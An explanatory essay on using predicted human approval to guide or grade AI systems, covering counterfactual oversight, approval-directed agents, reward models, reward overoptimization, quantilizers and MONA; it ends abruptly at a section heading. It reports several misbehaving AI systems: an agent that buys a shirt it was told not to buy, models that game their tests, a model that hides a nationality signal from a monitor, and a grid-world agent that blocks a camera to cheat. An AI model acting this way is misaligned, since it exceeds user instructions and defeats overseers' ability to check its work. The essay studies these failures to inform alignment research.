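# Using predictions of human decisions to guide or evaluate AI systems' choices

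## What does it mean to use a predicted human decision?

An AI system uses a predicted human decision when it acts on a forecast of what a person would decide instead of asking them. Developers can use the same kind of forecast to evaluate what a system has already done. Predictions are useful mainly because people are slow to answer and not always available, and a system that takes thousands of actions a day cannot wait for a person to rule on each one. Developers already use a version of this idea to train chatbots, and some researchers have proposed using it to keep far more capable systems close to what people want.

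Suppose a purchasing agent is a program that shops with its owner's account. The owner drinks one brand of coffee and has told the agent to keep the kitchen stocked and spend no more than $300 on any one order. At 3 a.m., while the owner is asleep, the roaster puts a year's supply on sale for $280, 60% off, with no returns. The offer ends at 5 a.m., and the agent has never placed an order like it.

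The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, notes that older payment systems assume a human is there to click "buy". AP2 is a technical standard for purchases by AI agents. In its "Human Not Present" mode, the user approves a set of constraints in advance, and the agent later signs for the purchase on its own. The constraints rule out some purchases, but they don't determine whether the agent should place a particular coffee order that is under the limit. The agent can wake the user, let the offer lapse, buy because the rules allow it, or estimate what the user would say.

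The estimate comes from a **predictor**, a model that forecasts what a given person or group, the **overseer**, would decide, approve or judge. Here the overseer is the owner. *Machine Learning for Modeling Human Decisions* (Reichman, Peterson and Griffiths, 2024) describes such a model as a function that maps a choice problem to a human decision, or to a probability for each possible decision. The model is tested by the size of its errors on problems outside the training data.

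A predicted decision can be one of three kinds. Suppose the agent does send an alert at 3 a.m., and the owner sees $280 and taps "no" to get back to sleep. That is the **actual decision**, what the person really does or clicks under ordinary conditions. At breakfast, after checking the cupboard and working out how many bags they use per week, the owner would have said yes. That is the **considered decision**, the one a person would reach after ample time to think, with the facts they already have or can look up. The agent, however, has access to the roaster's stock data, which show that this batch goes stale in four months, a fact missing from the product page. The **informed decision** is what the person would decide if they also knew and understood the relevant facts the machine has, and here it is no again. A predictor fitted to 3 a.m. taps would get this order right, but only because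 the owner wanted to go back to sleep.

People sometimes click on things they have not considered. Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Can’t Explain Why It Randomly Ordered its Human Meat Proxy*, reports that an investor, Matt Smith, received 72 eggs that were not on his shopping list. His agent could not explain why it had chosen them but, by its own account, it had put them in a cart that Smith checked out himself. Taken literally, his decision was to buy 72 eggs, and a predictor trained on checkouts would count that as approval.

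### Three uses

A forecast can guide the agent's choice. If the predicted chance of approval is high enough, the agent buys the coffee. A forecast can also score a choice the agent has already made. A company that runs a million of these agents cannot ask every owner about every order, so it might use a predictor to grade last night's purchases, then compare two versions of the agent by average grade and train the next version toward higher grades. Finally, a forecast can inform a decision left to a person, as when the agent leaves the coffee in a basket until morning with a note that the owner would probably turn it down.

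A wrong prediction has different consequences depending on how it is used. If it guides the system's choice, the system delivers coffee the owner would not have chosen. If it is used to score the choice, the score is wrong, which hardly matters once but matters a great deal if training carries the error into every later order. If it is given to the owner as advice, the owner can overrule it, unless the advice has already swayed their answer.

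A predicted decision does not give an AI system permission to act. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) describes a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders it anyway. The shop may well accept the order, because an access token that the user approved weeks earlier still works. A prediction that the user would like the shirt doesn't justify the order, since the user had already decided that the agent should not buy it.

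Some automated reviews also do not predict what the user would decide. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared three ways of deciding what an agent may do: the user approves every action, a model reviews each one, or the user writes standing rules beforehand. The model gave the same ruling on an action for every participant, so it could not reflect differences between them. For example, two people who ask for an airport ride may differ on whether the agent should check with them before booking it.

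### Decisions, outcomes and values

A bank can train one model to predict whether borrowers will repay and another to predict whether its loan officers would approve an applicant. It would check the first against repayment records and the second against the officers' past decisions. If the officers have been rejecting creditworthy applicants from one part of town, a bank that follows perfect predictions of their decisions will reject those applicants too, and the model's accuracy score won't show the mistake because it only measures agreement with the officers.

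A model can also be better than others at a task but worse at predicting what people do in it. In *S1CogBench*, Hou (2026) tested seven openly available models on a card-sorting task, in which the player has to work out the sorting rule from feedback and the rule changes along the way. Under the standard setup, a model called Nox played best, with 32.1% of choices correct, where guessing gets 25%. But Nox did worse than guessing at predicting what human players had chosen. It gave the human's choice a typical probability of about 21% (converted from Hou's log scores), compared with 25% for a uniform guess and 26% for Minitaur, a model with extra training on records of human behaviour. On another task, however, about when to explore and when to stick with a known option, Nox was the best of the seven at both playing and predicting people's choices. And when every model took its most probable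 option in the card-sorting task, Minitaur, which had predicted people better than Nox, also played best.

A person's values are even harder to infer from predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that even a machine able to predict everything a person will do could conclude very little about what that person wants. They split the person into a reward function R, which is what the person wants, and a planner p, which is how the person turns aims into actions, biases included. Behaviour is then p(R). Any behaviour is compatible with any R, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

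Suppose the owner refuses every overnight offer. The owner might want to save money and be good at it, want bargains but reliably press the wrong button, or not care and refuse by reflex. The refusals fit all three explanations equally well, and the forecast is "no" in each case, but a helpful agent would treat the owner quite differently depending on which one was true.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring simple explanations of what people do doesn't rule out absurd ones, because degenerate explanations are among the simplest available. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the sensible explanation produces another that is about as simple but has exactly opposite aims. Inferring what people want therefore requires assumptions about how they go wrong, which observation alone cannot supply. People do make such assumptions about each other, and often agree. *Learning the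 Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) illustrates the benefit of writing them down. Its method infers preferences, beliefs and biases together from moves in a small grid world, and captures the range of explanations that human observers offer for ambiguous moves. However, choices in a grid world are much simpler than real decisions such as how to manage a household budget.

Tan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so a preference is a product of someone's values and a poor substitute for them.

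Even a perfect forecast of a choice therefore doesn't show that the choice is good. The owner may be half asleep, mistaken about the coffee, or want something that harms a third person, and an accurate forecast will reproduce these problems. Predicting decisions still has a large advantage over predicting a person's true values, because only a predicted decision can be checked by asking the person.

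### The general rule

In symbols, the method is:

a* = the action a that maximises E[ V_H(a, s, C) ]

Here V is the verdict that overseer H would give on action a in situation s under stated conditions C. E is the expected value, the average over whatever the predictor leaves uncertain. A system that follows this rule is an approval-directed agent, the subject of the next section.

The letters leave many choices unspecified, including which actions are candidates for **a**. If the only candidates are "buy" and "don't buy", the agent cannot order one month's supply or wait until breakfast to decide, though the owner might have preferred either. A very long list creates a different problem, because a wider search is more likely to find an action that the predictor overrates.

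**V** needs a scale, and the choice of scale can change the decision. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the purchase would please the owner and a 20% chance that it would infuriate them. On a yes-or-no scale, buying scores 0.8 and beats any option with a lower chance of approval. On a scale that measures strength of feeling, with +2 for pleased, −10 for furious and 0 for letting the offer lapse, buying scores 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 10 = −0.4. That is worse than letting the offer lapse, so the agent should not buy the coffee.

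**H** may be more than one person, even if the account has only one name on it. Two people may share the kitchen, and one of them may drink tea, so someone has to choose how to combine their verdicts. In practice, **s** is a description of the situation, and the same situation can be described in different ways. "Your usual coffee at 60% off" and "$280, non-refundable" describe the same order, but they would not always get the same answer. If the agent writes the description, its wording influences the verdict.

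**C** leaves the most to specify. It covers how long H thinks, what H may look up, what the machine tells H, whether H answers before the delivery or after tasting the coffee, and whether H has already seen the forecast. Actual, considered and informed decisions are different settings of C, and some are easier to learn than others. Every tap on a phone or click on a coding agent's permission prompt records an actual decision. A considered decision leaves a record only if someone gives the person time to think and the person uses it. For an informed decision, someone also has to explain the machine's facts so that the person understands them. Data are therefore plentiful for actual decisions, the setting few people would choose on reflection. This makes it easy to mistake a predictor fitted to clicks for a predictor of what people want.

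### Reward models already do a version of this

A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, chosen to change how the model behaves. Chatbots are language models fine-tuned partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which depends on predicted human judgments.

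Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the basic steps of the method, known as RLHF. Developers first train a language model to follow requests. They then collect human comparisons between answers and use them to train a **reward model**, which scores an answer as people would. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a longer process, which also includes training on problems whose answers a program can check.

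The reward model is a predictor in the sense used here. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), an influential early paper, notes that the learned reward function can be read as a "preference-predictor". Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips from Atari games and simulated robots and said which was better. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the agent relied on the predictor for the rest. About an hour of human feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

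Most reward models turn comparisons into scores with the Bradley–Terry formula, which dates from 1952. If answer i has score r_i and answer j has score r_j, the probability that a person prefers i is:

P(i over j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j))

Suppose 75 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. The best-fitting scores are about 1.10 apart, because e^1.10 is about 3 and 3/(3 + 1) is 0.75. If 75 of 100 also prefer B to a third answer, D, then A's score is about 2.20 above D's, and the formula predicts that 90% of people would choose A over D, though nobody has compared them. In a real reward model, a neural network computes the score from the text of the request and the answer. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The trained network can then score answers that no person has read. Christiano and colleagues liken the scores to Elo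 ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts the odds of a win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted preference never exceeds 95%, however large the gap in scores.

Only the differences between scores affect the predicted probabilities. Adding 50 to every score changes none of them, so no particular score marks the point where disapproval turns into approval. Lambert similarly notes that the answer people choose in the data is often not correct, only better than the alternative. A reward model for shopping might give one year's supply of coffee a much higher score than ten years' supply without indicating whether the owner wants either, so "buy nothing" has to be among the options.

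In the general rule, a is the answer, s is the user's request, and C stands for the conditions the raters worked under. For Christiano and colleagues' contractors, those conditions were a task description of one or two sentences and an average of three to five seconds per comparison. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists time pressure, instructions and cultural context among the influences on such judgments, and warns that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong. The formula treats human error as noise that fades as the gap between two options grows, but Tan and colleagues stress that people's errors are often systematic. If most raters favor confident answers, the reward model learns to score confidence as quality. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), the score represents whatever aspects of the answer the rater is using.

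It is also unclear whom H refers to. Developers usually pool comparisons from many raters, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) argues that pooling does not recover a neutral "human preference". The resulting score reflects a particular way of combining the raters' preferences, which depends on how the developers sampled the comparisons and on the model and training objective they chose. Developers have in effect picked a voting rule, though few would say they set out to do so.

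The formula leaves open several questions that determine whether the rule is a sensible way to buy coffee, let alone to do anything more important. How often does the predictor match the person, particularly on orders unlike any before? Which of the person's possible decisions should it match? What should happen when the system has facts that the person lacks? How do people behave, and what do systems learn to do, once the predictions have consequences? How would anyone find out that the predictions had gone wrong, if they were meant to replace asking the person?

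## How would an AI act on predicted approval?

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also led the backflip experiment, has proposed two ways to do it. The first, **counterfactual oversight**, deals with the cost of asking. A person answers a tiny random share of the system's questions, and the system always acts on a forecast of the answer. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, an essay from Christiano's blog on AI control, describes the procedure:

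1. The system reaches a point where it needs a person's decision.
2. It flips a biased coin that comes up heads very rarely, say 0.001% of the time.
3. On heads, it sends the person the case with the relevant context, and the person answers, possibly long afterwards.
4. On heads or tails, it predicts what the person would say if the coin came up heads, and acts on that prediction.

Even when the coin lands heads, the system doesn't wait for the person to decide. Developers use the person's actual decision later to train and check the predictor. These randomly chosen cases, in which the person really decides, are called **audits**.

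The system predicts what the person will say if the coin comes up heads. The coin sometimes does come up heads, so someone can compare the predictions with the person's real answers. This check only works if the system cannot tell how the coin will land. Otherwise, it might predict well when it expects heads and badly when it expects tails, and nobody would notice the bad predictions.

Suppose a company's AI purchasing agents make a million decisions a day and send 0.001% of them to a person. That person would have about ten decisions to make and could spend half an hour on each, finishing in five hours. Ruling on all million would leave less than a tenth of a second for each, even working around the clock. Sending so few decisions to a person saves labour and also lets the system learn to predict more careful judgments. It can then act within a second on its prediction of what a person would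 decide after an afternoon's thought. The overseer could even be a committee or, in Christiano's extreme example, an electorate.

Christiano gives two reasons to keep some chance of asking a person even when the predictor is good. People who are consulted very rarely will forget how to do the job, and the predictor needs data. A strong predictor needs fewer real answers than a weak one because it can also use other evidence. For example, someone who asks movers to be careful with the boxes will presumably object to a plan that involves dropping them. The number of audits needed depends on how rare and how serious the mistakes are.

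Christiano argues that with a strong predictor, every failure is either a bad prediction or a mistake that would also have happened with a person in charge. He concedes that a weak predictor will make errors a person would have caught, but says the system won't fail by having different preferences from its overseer. That is reasonable if the errors aren't systematic. But if the system searches for the option with the highest predicted score, it will tend to choose options the predictor overrates.

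The essay also suggests recording the circumstances of a decision someone had to make in a hurry, having people think it through at length, and checking whether the machine or the hurried person better predicted their conclusion. If the machine did, the case for leaving such decisions to a hurried person is much weaker. Christiano applies this even to autonomous weapons, though he says he worries more that they could make killing cheap and riskless for the killer.

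### The approval-directed agent

Counterfactual oversight is a way to get answers with little human effort. Christiano's other proposal, from 2014, uses such answers to choose actions. An **approval-directed agent** estimates how highly the overseer would rate each available action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. In one version, the agent asks a question-answering system how good the overseer would say each action is, from 0 to 1, if they understood the situation and had a few hours to think.

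The usual alternative is a goal-directed agent, which picks actions for the outcomes it expects them to produce. If the coffee agent's goal were to keep the kitchen stocked as cheaply as possible, it might open a store credit card in the owner's name to get 15% off, something the owner never thought to forbid. An approval-directed agent would estimate whether the owner would approve of opening the card, so nobody would need to have thought of credit cards beforehand.

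Christiano claims that approval-directed agents have several advantages. No one has to specify a final goal correctly the first time. An agent with a wrong goal may never correct it, and has reason to hide the problem from people who would. An approval-directed agent makes a new prediction in each situation, and the overseer can approve of changes to the agent's design or even of a better overseer. Failures should also be milder. If the overseer rates proposals carelessly, the agent behaves carelessly, which is annoying but hardly hostile, and someone will probably notice. He makes an exception for an overseer who approves of actions that conceal the mistake.

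Christiano also admits a serious limit, which is that the agent's decisions are no better than the weaker of agent and overseer would allow. In chess, the agent won't play a queen sacrifice that it knows wins in twelve moves if the overseer would rate it a blunder even after studying the board for a few hours. Nor will it play a brilliant move that the overseer would love but that the agent is too weak to find. This hardly matters for coffee, but people want advanced AI largely for things they cannot work out themselves. He proposes strengthening the overseer along with the agent, for example by giving the overseer AI assistants, so that each improvement is small enough for the previous overseer to judge. The ratings also have to reflect how bad a failure would be, or an agent might drive over a bridge that is merely likely to hold.

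The claim that such an agent has no goal faces a further difficulty. To predict what a person would conclude after two weeks of work on a hard problem, a predictor has to choose which lines of thought to follow, which is a kind of planning. A predictor could be very good at planning but only mediocre at identifying the person's aim, so it might do well throughout training and later output a competent plan for the wrong aim. Christiano replies that the agent's internal steps can be approval-directed too, so that it runs a calculation because the overseer would approve of running it. He accepts that the lowest-level steps can't be chosen this way, because no one has an opinion about moving data between two registers.

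### Why predict verdicts instead of inferring values?

An AI that knew its owner's values could act on them directly, without predicting the owner's approval. But Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour alone doesn't reveal a person's values. One explanation that always fits is that the person wants to do exactly what they do, so an owner who taps "no" at 3 a.m. must value tapping "no" at 3 a.m. for its own sake.

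Armstrong and Mindermann also consider how bad a wrong guess about a person's reward function could be. They measure this by regret, the gap between what a policy achieves and the best it could have achieved, judged by the person's real reward function. Drawing on an earlier theorem, they show that whatever policy the machine follows, some reward function compatible with the person's behaviour gives it at least half the largest possible regret. Even a cautious policy can't avoid this without further assumptions about how people go wrong.

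An approval-directed agent needs only the owner's behaviour, p(R), so it doesn't have to separate what the owner wants, R, from the planner, p, that turns those wants into decisions. But it also inherits every flaw in p, so if the owner always underrates slow leaks, the agent will too.

Letting the overseer think "at length" is supposed to help because people catch some of their own errors when they have time. This assumes that people make fewer errors after a few hours of thought, which seems fairly safe for a simple decision such as one about coffee. Christiano considers a few hours close enough to ordinary life, but he is wary of stretching the assumption further. He worries that someone who thinks for a very long time, or who comes to believe they are inside a thought experiment, might end up with different concerns altogether.

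### Tonight's judgment or tomorrow's yes?

Suppose the coffee agent aims for the owner's approval at breakfast. It could earn that approval by buying well, but it could also put the price in small print or ask while the owner is on the phone. If these tricks work, they score well, because the agent is maximising the chance that the owner will approve.

Now suppose the agent predicts how the owner would judge its whole plan if shown it tonight. The plan is to "order a year's supply and put the price in small print". The owner would say no to that, so the agent rejects the plan, even though the owner would have said yes in the morning if the agent had carried it out.

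Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), drew this contrast in *Stable Pointers to Value II* (2018). He starts from wireheading, in which a system gets a high reward by tampering with whatever supplies the reward. A standard reinforcement learner predicts its reward and maximises it, so it has an incentive to tamper. Designers can remove this incentive by having the agent score future plans with its present reward function, which gives tampering no value. Demski calls this the easy problem. The hard problem arises when the reward function is defined as how much a human likes the result, because humans can be manipulated too. Approval-directed agents use the same solution again, with the human's judgment of each action replacing the reward function.

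The protection is only as good as the forecast, and it weakens as the search widens. If the agent also searches over ways to describe its plan, it may find a wording that would fool tonight's owner as well. Judging one action at a time leaves less room for this than judging long sequences, and so does an overseer who is smarter than whatever generates the proposals. (Whether a real overseer's opinions shift under this treatment is another matter.)

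Demski's post also describes a problem with the training data. If a system learns what counts as building a bridge from examples that people have labelled, the rule "whatever people labelled as building a bridge" will always fit those examples at least as well as the intended rule, because the labels are the data. Adding counterexamples doesn't help, since people label those too. For the coffee agent, "the database records a yes" fits past cases at least as well as "the owner approves", and an agent that had learned the database rule might write a yes into the database. Demski tentatively suggests asking people about imaginary cases in which no one is there to do the labelling, so that the two rules give different answers.

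Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies how brain-like AI might work, took up Demski's contrast in March 2026. Byrnes has never believed in the training methods that Christiano hoped would produce approval-directed agents, but he thinks the idea itself may be worth saving. He uses pride as an example. Alex admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love Hugh to think Alex is honest. Alex could probably fool Hugh, but as soon as Alex considers doing so, Alex imagines Hugh being appalled and drops the plan. Byrnes argues that if human brains can work this way, approval-direction is at least compatible with powerful general intelligence.

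Byrnes sees two problems, both stemming from questions Demski raised, and says he has no solution to either. First, no person can inspect the billions or trillions of plans a capable AI would consider, so a learned substitute has to do it, and the substitute's judgments may differ from the real person's. Alex's imagined Hugh has the same weakness, since nothing corrects him if the real Hugh, or honesty itself, turns out to be different. Second, the substitute cannot judge ideas the person doesn't understand. An AI that is inventing new nanotechnology will come up with lines of research whose names mean nothing to its overseer, and a perfect prediction of the overseer's reaction would show only incomprehension.

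### Searching for the highest score

The first of Byrnes's problems gets worse the harder a system searches. For example, suppose an agent chooses among 1,000 actions whose true approval scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The predictor's errors follow the same distribution and are independent of the true scores. The agent takes the action with the highest predicted score.

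A predicted score is a true score plus an error, so its standard deviation is √(1 + 1), or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 3.24, so the highest predicted score averages about 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.6.

How good is it really? Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the formula for this case. With both means at zero:

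expected true score = predicted score × Var(true) / (Var(true) + Var(error))

Both variances are 1, so the action's true score is half of the predicted 4.6, or about 2.3, and the other half is prediction error. The agent chose the action with the highest predicted score, which favors actions that are both good and overrated by the predictor. With a perfect predictor, it would have found an action worth 3.2.

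A developer who checked the predictor's accuracy on a few hundred actions picked at random would miss the 2.3-point overestimate, because the errors on such actions average zero. The overestimate appears only among the actions the agent chooses, so those are the ones to audit.

A noisier predictor also gives the winning option a higher predicted score. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, that score rises to about 7.2, while the option's true score falls to about 1.4. Anyone who compared the two predictors by their winners' predicted scores would choose the noisier one.

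Still, 2.3 is well above the average action's 0, and with normal errors a wider search always improves the choice a little, even as the prediction becomes more inflated. The average maximum of N draws grows roughly as √(2 log N), a classical result that *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) uses to analyse this kind of selection.

Heavy-tailed errors are different. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values are rare but much more common than in a bell curve. As a crude example, suppose the predictor is exactly right about almost every action, but one action in a thousand triggers a flaw and gets a score of 10 regardless of its merits. If several actions trigger the flaw, the agent picks among them at random.

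| Actions searched | Normal errors: predicted score of winner | Normal errors: true score | Rare flaw: true score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 0.0 |

The predictor with the rare flaw is the better one when the AI chooses among 100 actions. If the AI searches 10,000, it is practically certain to hit the flaw, and the action it chooses is no better than one picked at random. An action can get a very high score because it is very good or because the predictor greatly overrates it, and when the predictor's errors have a heavier tail than the actions' true merit, a very high score nearly always comes from an error.

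Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved a general result about choosing actions by a score that contains errors. (Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the expected true value of actions scoring above a threshold falls back to the average as the threshold rises. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, it can rise without limit. They also sampled the scores of two open reward models and found them mostly consistent with light tails. This is encouraging, but they doubt that real errors are independent of true value, and they expect that future reward models could have heavy-tailed errors.

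### How much does this happen in practice?

Gao and colleagues made the first careful measurements. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores "gold". They had it choose between pairs of answers, trained smaller reward models to predict its choices, and then optimised a language model's answers against the smaller models. One method was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the smaller reward model picks the one it scores highest, as in the worked example.

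The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the predicted score went on rising. For best-of-n, the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the chosen answers have moved from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the predictor. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β. At twice that distance the gain is all gone. For best-of-n the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so picking from 1,000 answers gives a d of about 2.4. The team fitted the curve to searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000.

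Normally distributed, independent errors cannot produce such a fall. Gao and colleagues point out that it must have had another cause, either a different distribution of errors or a predictor that breaks down on unusual answers. They found that larger predictors and more data helped, but predictors trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Penalising the language model for straying from its starting point, a standard precaution, helped about as much as stopping training early.

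How far is it safe to optimise with a given amount of data? Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the achievable gain in true score grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons behind the predictor and K is the divergence allowed. Whichever term is smaller sets the limit. If K is too small, the developer wastes data. If it is too large, the system starts to exploit the predictor's errors. They proved the law for a simplified model with normally distributed rewards, then tested how the best achievable gain depended on M, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Without noise in the labels, the predicted curve explained 97 to 99% of the variation. It held up nearly as well when random noise flipped about a third of the labels.

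The square root of a logarithm grows extremely slowly, so if the law holds exactly, doubling the gain a developer can get from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is a poor way to make heavy optimisation safe. Fresh feedback on the system's latest behaviour is better, but *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, also reports diminishing returns from repeatedly retraining the reward model.

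Both sets of experiments used a gold model in place of people, which makes the measurements clean. But real overseers can get tired or fall for flattery, so the results with them could well be worse.

### Searching less

The most cautious remedy is for the agent to predict what its owner would do and do that, rather than search for the action with the highest predicted approval. An imitating agent still makes prediction errors, but it doesn't select for errors that make an action look better than it is. Its decisions can't be better than the owner's, though it can make them when the owner is unavailable.

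A **quantilizer** is a compromise between imitating trusted behaviour and maximising a predicted score. Jessica Taylor, then at MIRI, proposed it in a paper that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced. She was concerned about goals that leave something out, as when an agent told to make money on the stock market crashes the market in the process. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people already trust, such as the things owners ordinarily do. It ranks these actions by predicted score and picks at random from the top fraction q. When q is 100%, it imitates the original distribution, and as q shrinks, it comes closer to maximising the score.

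With q = 1%, the quantilizer's choices in the example with normal errors have an average true score of 1.9, a little below the maximiser's 2.3. In the example with the rare flaw, a tenth of the top 1% of actions are flawed, so the quantilizer picks a flawed action a tenth of the time. Its average true score stays at about 2.4 however large the pool becomes, whereas the maximiser's falls to zero.

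Under this rule, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so the expected amount of any harm, including harms nobody has thought of, is at most 1/q times what it was. *When to use quantilization* explains that no other rule achieves a higher score under the same cap, and that full maximising offers no such guarantee.

However, the guarantee applies to each choice separately, so the total risk grows with the number of choices. If one trusted action in a million is disastrous, a quantilizer with q = 1% could pick a disastrous one as often as once in 10,000 choices. At a million choices a day, that allows up to a hundred disasters a day, compared with one from plain imitation. Someone also has to supply the trusted distribution, but people often most want an AI's help with actions that no person has ever taken.

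Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) rejects limited optimisation as a practical safeguard. Limiting optimisation restricts the agent's planning in harmless cases as much as in dangerous ones, and according to the report, the safety gained is unlikely to be worth the lost performance.

Another option is pessimism, which means lowering an action's score when the predictor has little evidence about it. If an owner has never bought in bulk, the predictor would have almost no evidence about whether they would approve of a year's supply of coffee, so that order would lose points. *From Curiosity to Caution* derives bounds that show an advantage for pessimistic selection over plain best-of-n in an idealised setting. But pessimism depends on detecting where the predictor is unreliable, so it would not correct a flaw that gives a confident 10 to a worthless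 action.

### Looking one step ahead

An agent can look less far into the future instead of searching less. This is worth trying because the most worrying failures take several steps, where early steps prepare for later ones.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) distinguishes objectives that score outcomes from objectives that score actions. It proves that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a fixed outcome-based objective will tend to cause a catastrophe, and that preventing this would take an impractical amount of information from the designer. The proof covers objectives learned from human choices. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions. For example, a robot with an untrained network just falls over, while a superintelligent robot that maximises an arbitrary reward could rearrange the world.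 The result can apply to an agent that maximises predicted approval of *outcomes*. It doesn't apply to one that maximises predicted approval of *actions*, though such an agent could still be unsafe. Marklund and colleagues also note a drawback of scoring actions, which is that only an outcome-based objective can reward a cure for cancer without anyone knowing how to find it.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned the action-based approach into a training method. MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts an agent to maximise the total of its present and future rewards. MONA adjusts it to maximise only

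r_I + r_A

for the action it is about to take. Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later on. The agent can still end up carrying out long plans, but the foresight comes from the overseer. Training never rewards it for setting up something that pays off later in a way the overseer didn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, name Christiano's approval-directed agents as a similar idea.

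The MONA paper compares its method with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, using the same reward signals for both. In one, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, so its measured reward went up while its code did badly on proper tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

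In another experiment, the model had to summarise a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decide on the loan from the summary alone. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, and a monitor penalised any mention of it. The ordinarily trained model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh teacher's finances as sound but said an English teacher's identical finances needed "careful consideration". It scored higher than should have been possible without knowing the nationality, and the monitor did not detect the signal. The MONA model did about as well as the permitted information allowed.

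The last setting was a small grid world in which an agent earns a reward for pushing a box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in. Ordinary training produced an agent that blocked the camera with one box and then pushed both into the hole. The fully myopic agent didn't learn to do this.

MONA depends on the overseer judging an action by how it looks beforehand. When Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's estimate in the loan task with the results of having a frozen copy of the model carry out the next step, the smuggling came back. Using hindsight to improve an overseer's ratings can therefore bring back the problem MONA was meant to remove.

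The method also doesn't prevent single-step tricks. A chatbot can flatter its user in one reply, and an agent still has a reason to make its next action look better to the rater than it is. MONA would also be unlikely to find anything like move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a mistake and later called brilliant, because no overseer would have approved it in advance. This is the limit Christiano described. Farquhar and colleagues accept it for systems much more capable than people. For the systems of 2025, they recommend better monitoring instead of MONA.

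In the grid world, the main comparison used a perfect overseer computed from the desired behaviour, but a practical system would use a learned one. Heath (2026) tried this in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, using two small classifiers to predict whether an action belonged to the intended behaviour and whether it belonged to the cheating. The difference between their outputs served as approval. In the reference runs, ordinary training had led to cheating 91.5% of the time, while MONA with perfect approval had led to the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. With learned approval, Heath's best agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. These were short pilot runs, mostly with a single random seed and around a thousandth of the original training. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so longer training might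 restore its ability to do the task or bring back the cheating.

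## How accurately can people's decisions be predicted?

In the best recent test on real choices, language models that could see someone's past decisions correctly predicted about three in four of that person's later decisions, compared with about half without that history. Some other studies report figures between about 68% and 88%. The studies differ in both their predictors and their measures, and some of the higher figures look much less impressive compared with random guessing.

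### Measuring accuracy

The simplest measure is the share of decisions the predictor gets right, but a useless predictor can score well on it. If the coffee drinker approves 95% of the orders their agent proposes, a predictor that always forecasts "yes" is 95% accurate but misses every refusal.

For answers on a scale, researchers usually give credit for near misses. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, a forecast of 6 is off by a sixth of the range and scores 0.83. Random guesses also get a lot of credit under this method.

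Log-likelihood takes the predictor's confidence into account. For each decision, the researcher computes −ln p, where p is the probability the predictor gave to what the person actually did. The average is the negative log-likelihood, and lower is better. A probability of 90% scores 0.11, 50% scores 0.69 and 10% scores 2.30, so confident mistakes raise the average sharply. The average can be converted back into a typical probability. For example, a predictor that gave 50% to every choice the person made would average 0.69.

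A predictor is calibrated if the owner approves about 80% of the orders to which it gives an 80% chance of approval. It can rank every order correctly by how likely the owner is to approve it and still be poorly calibrated, for example if all its probabilities are 30 points too high. An agent that buys whenever the predicted chance passes a threshold would then buy many things the owner doesn't want.

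### People don't always agree with themselves

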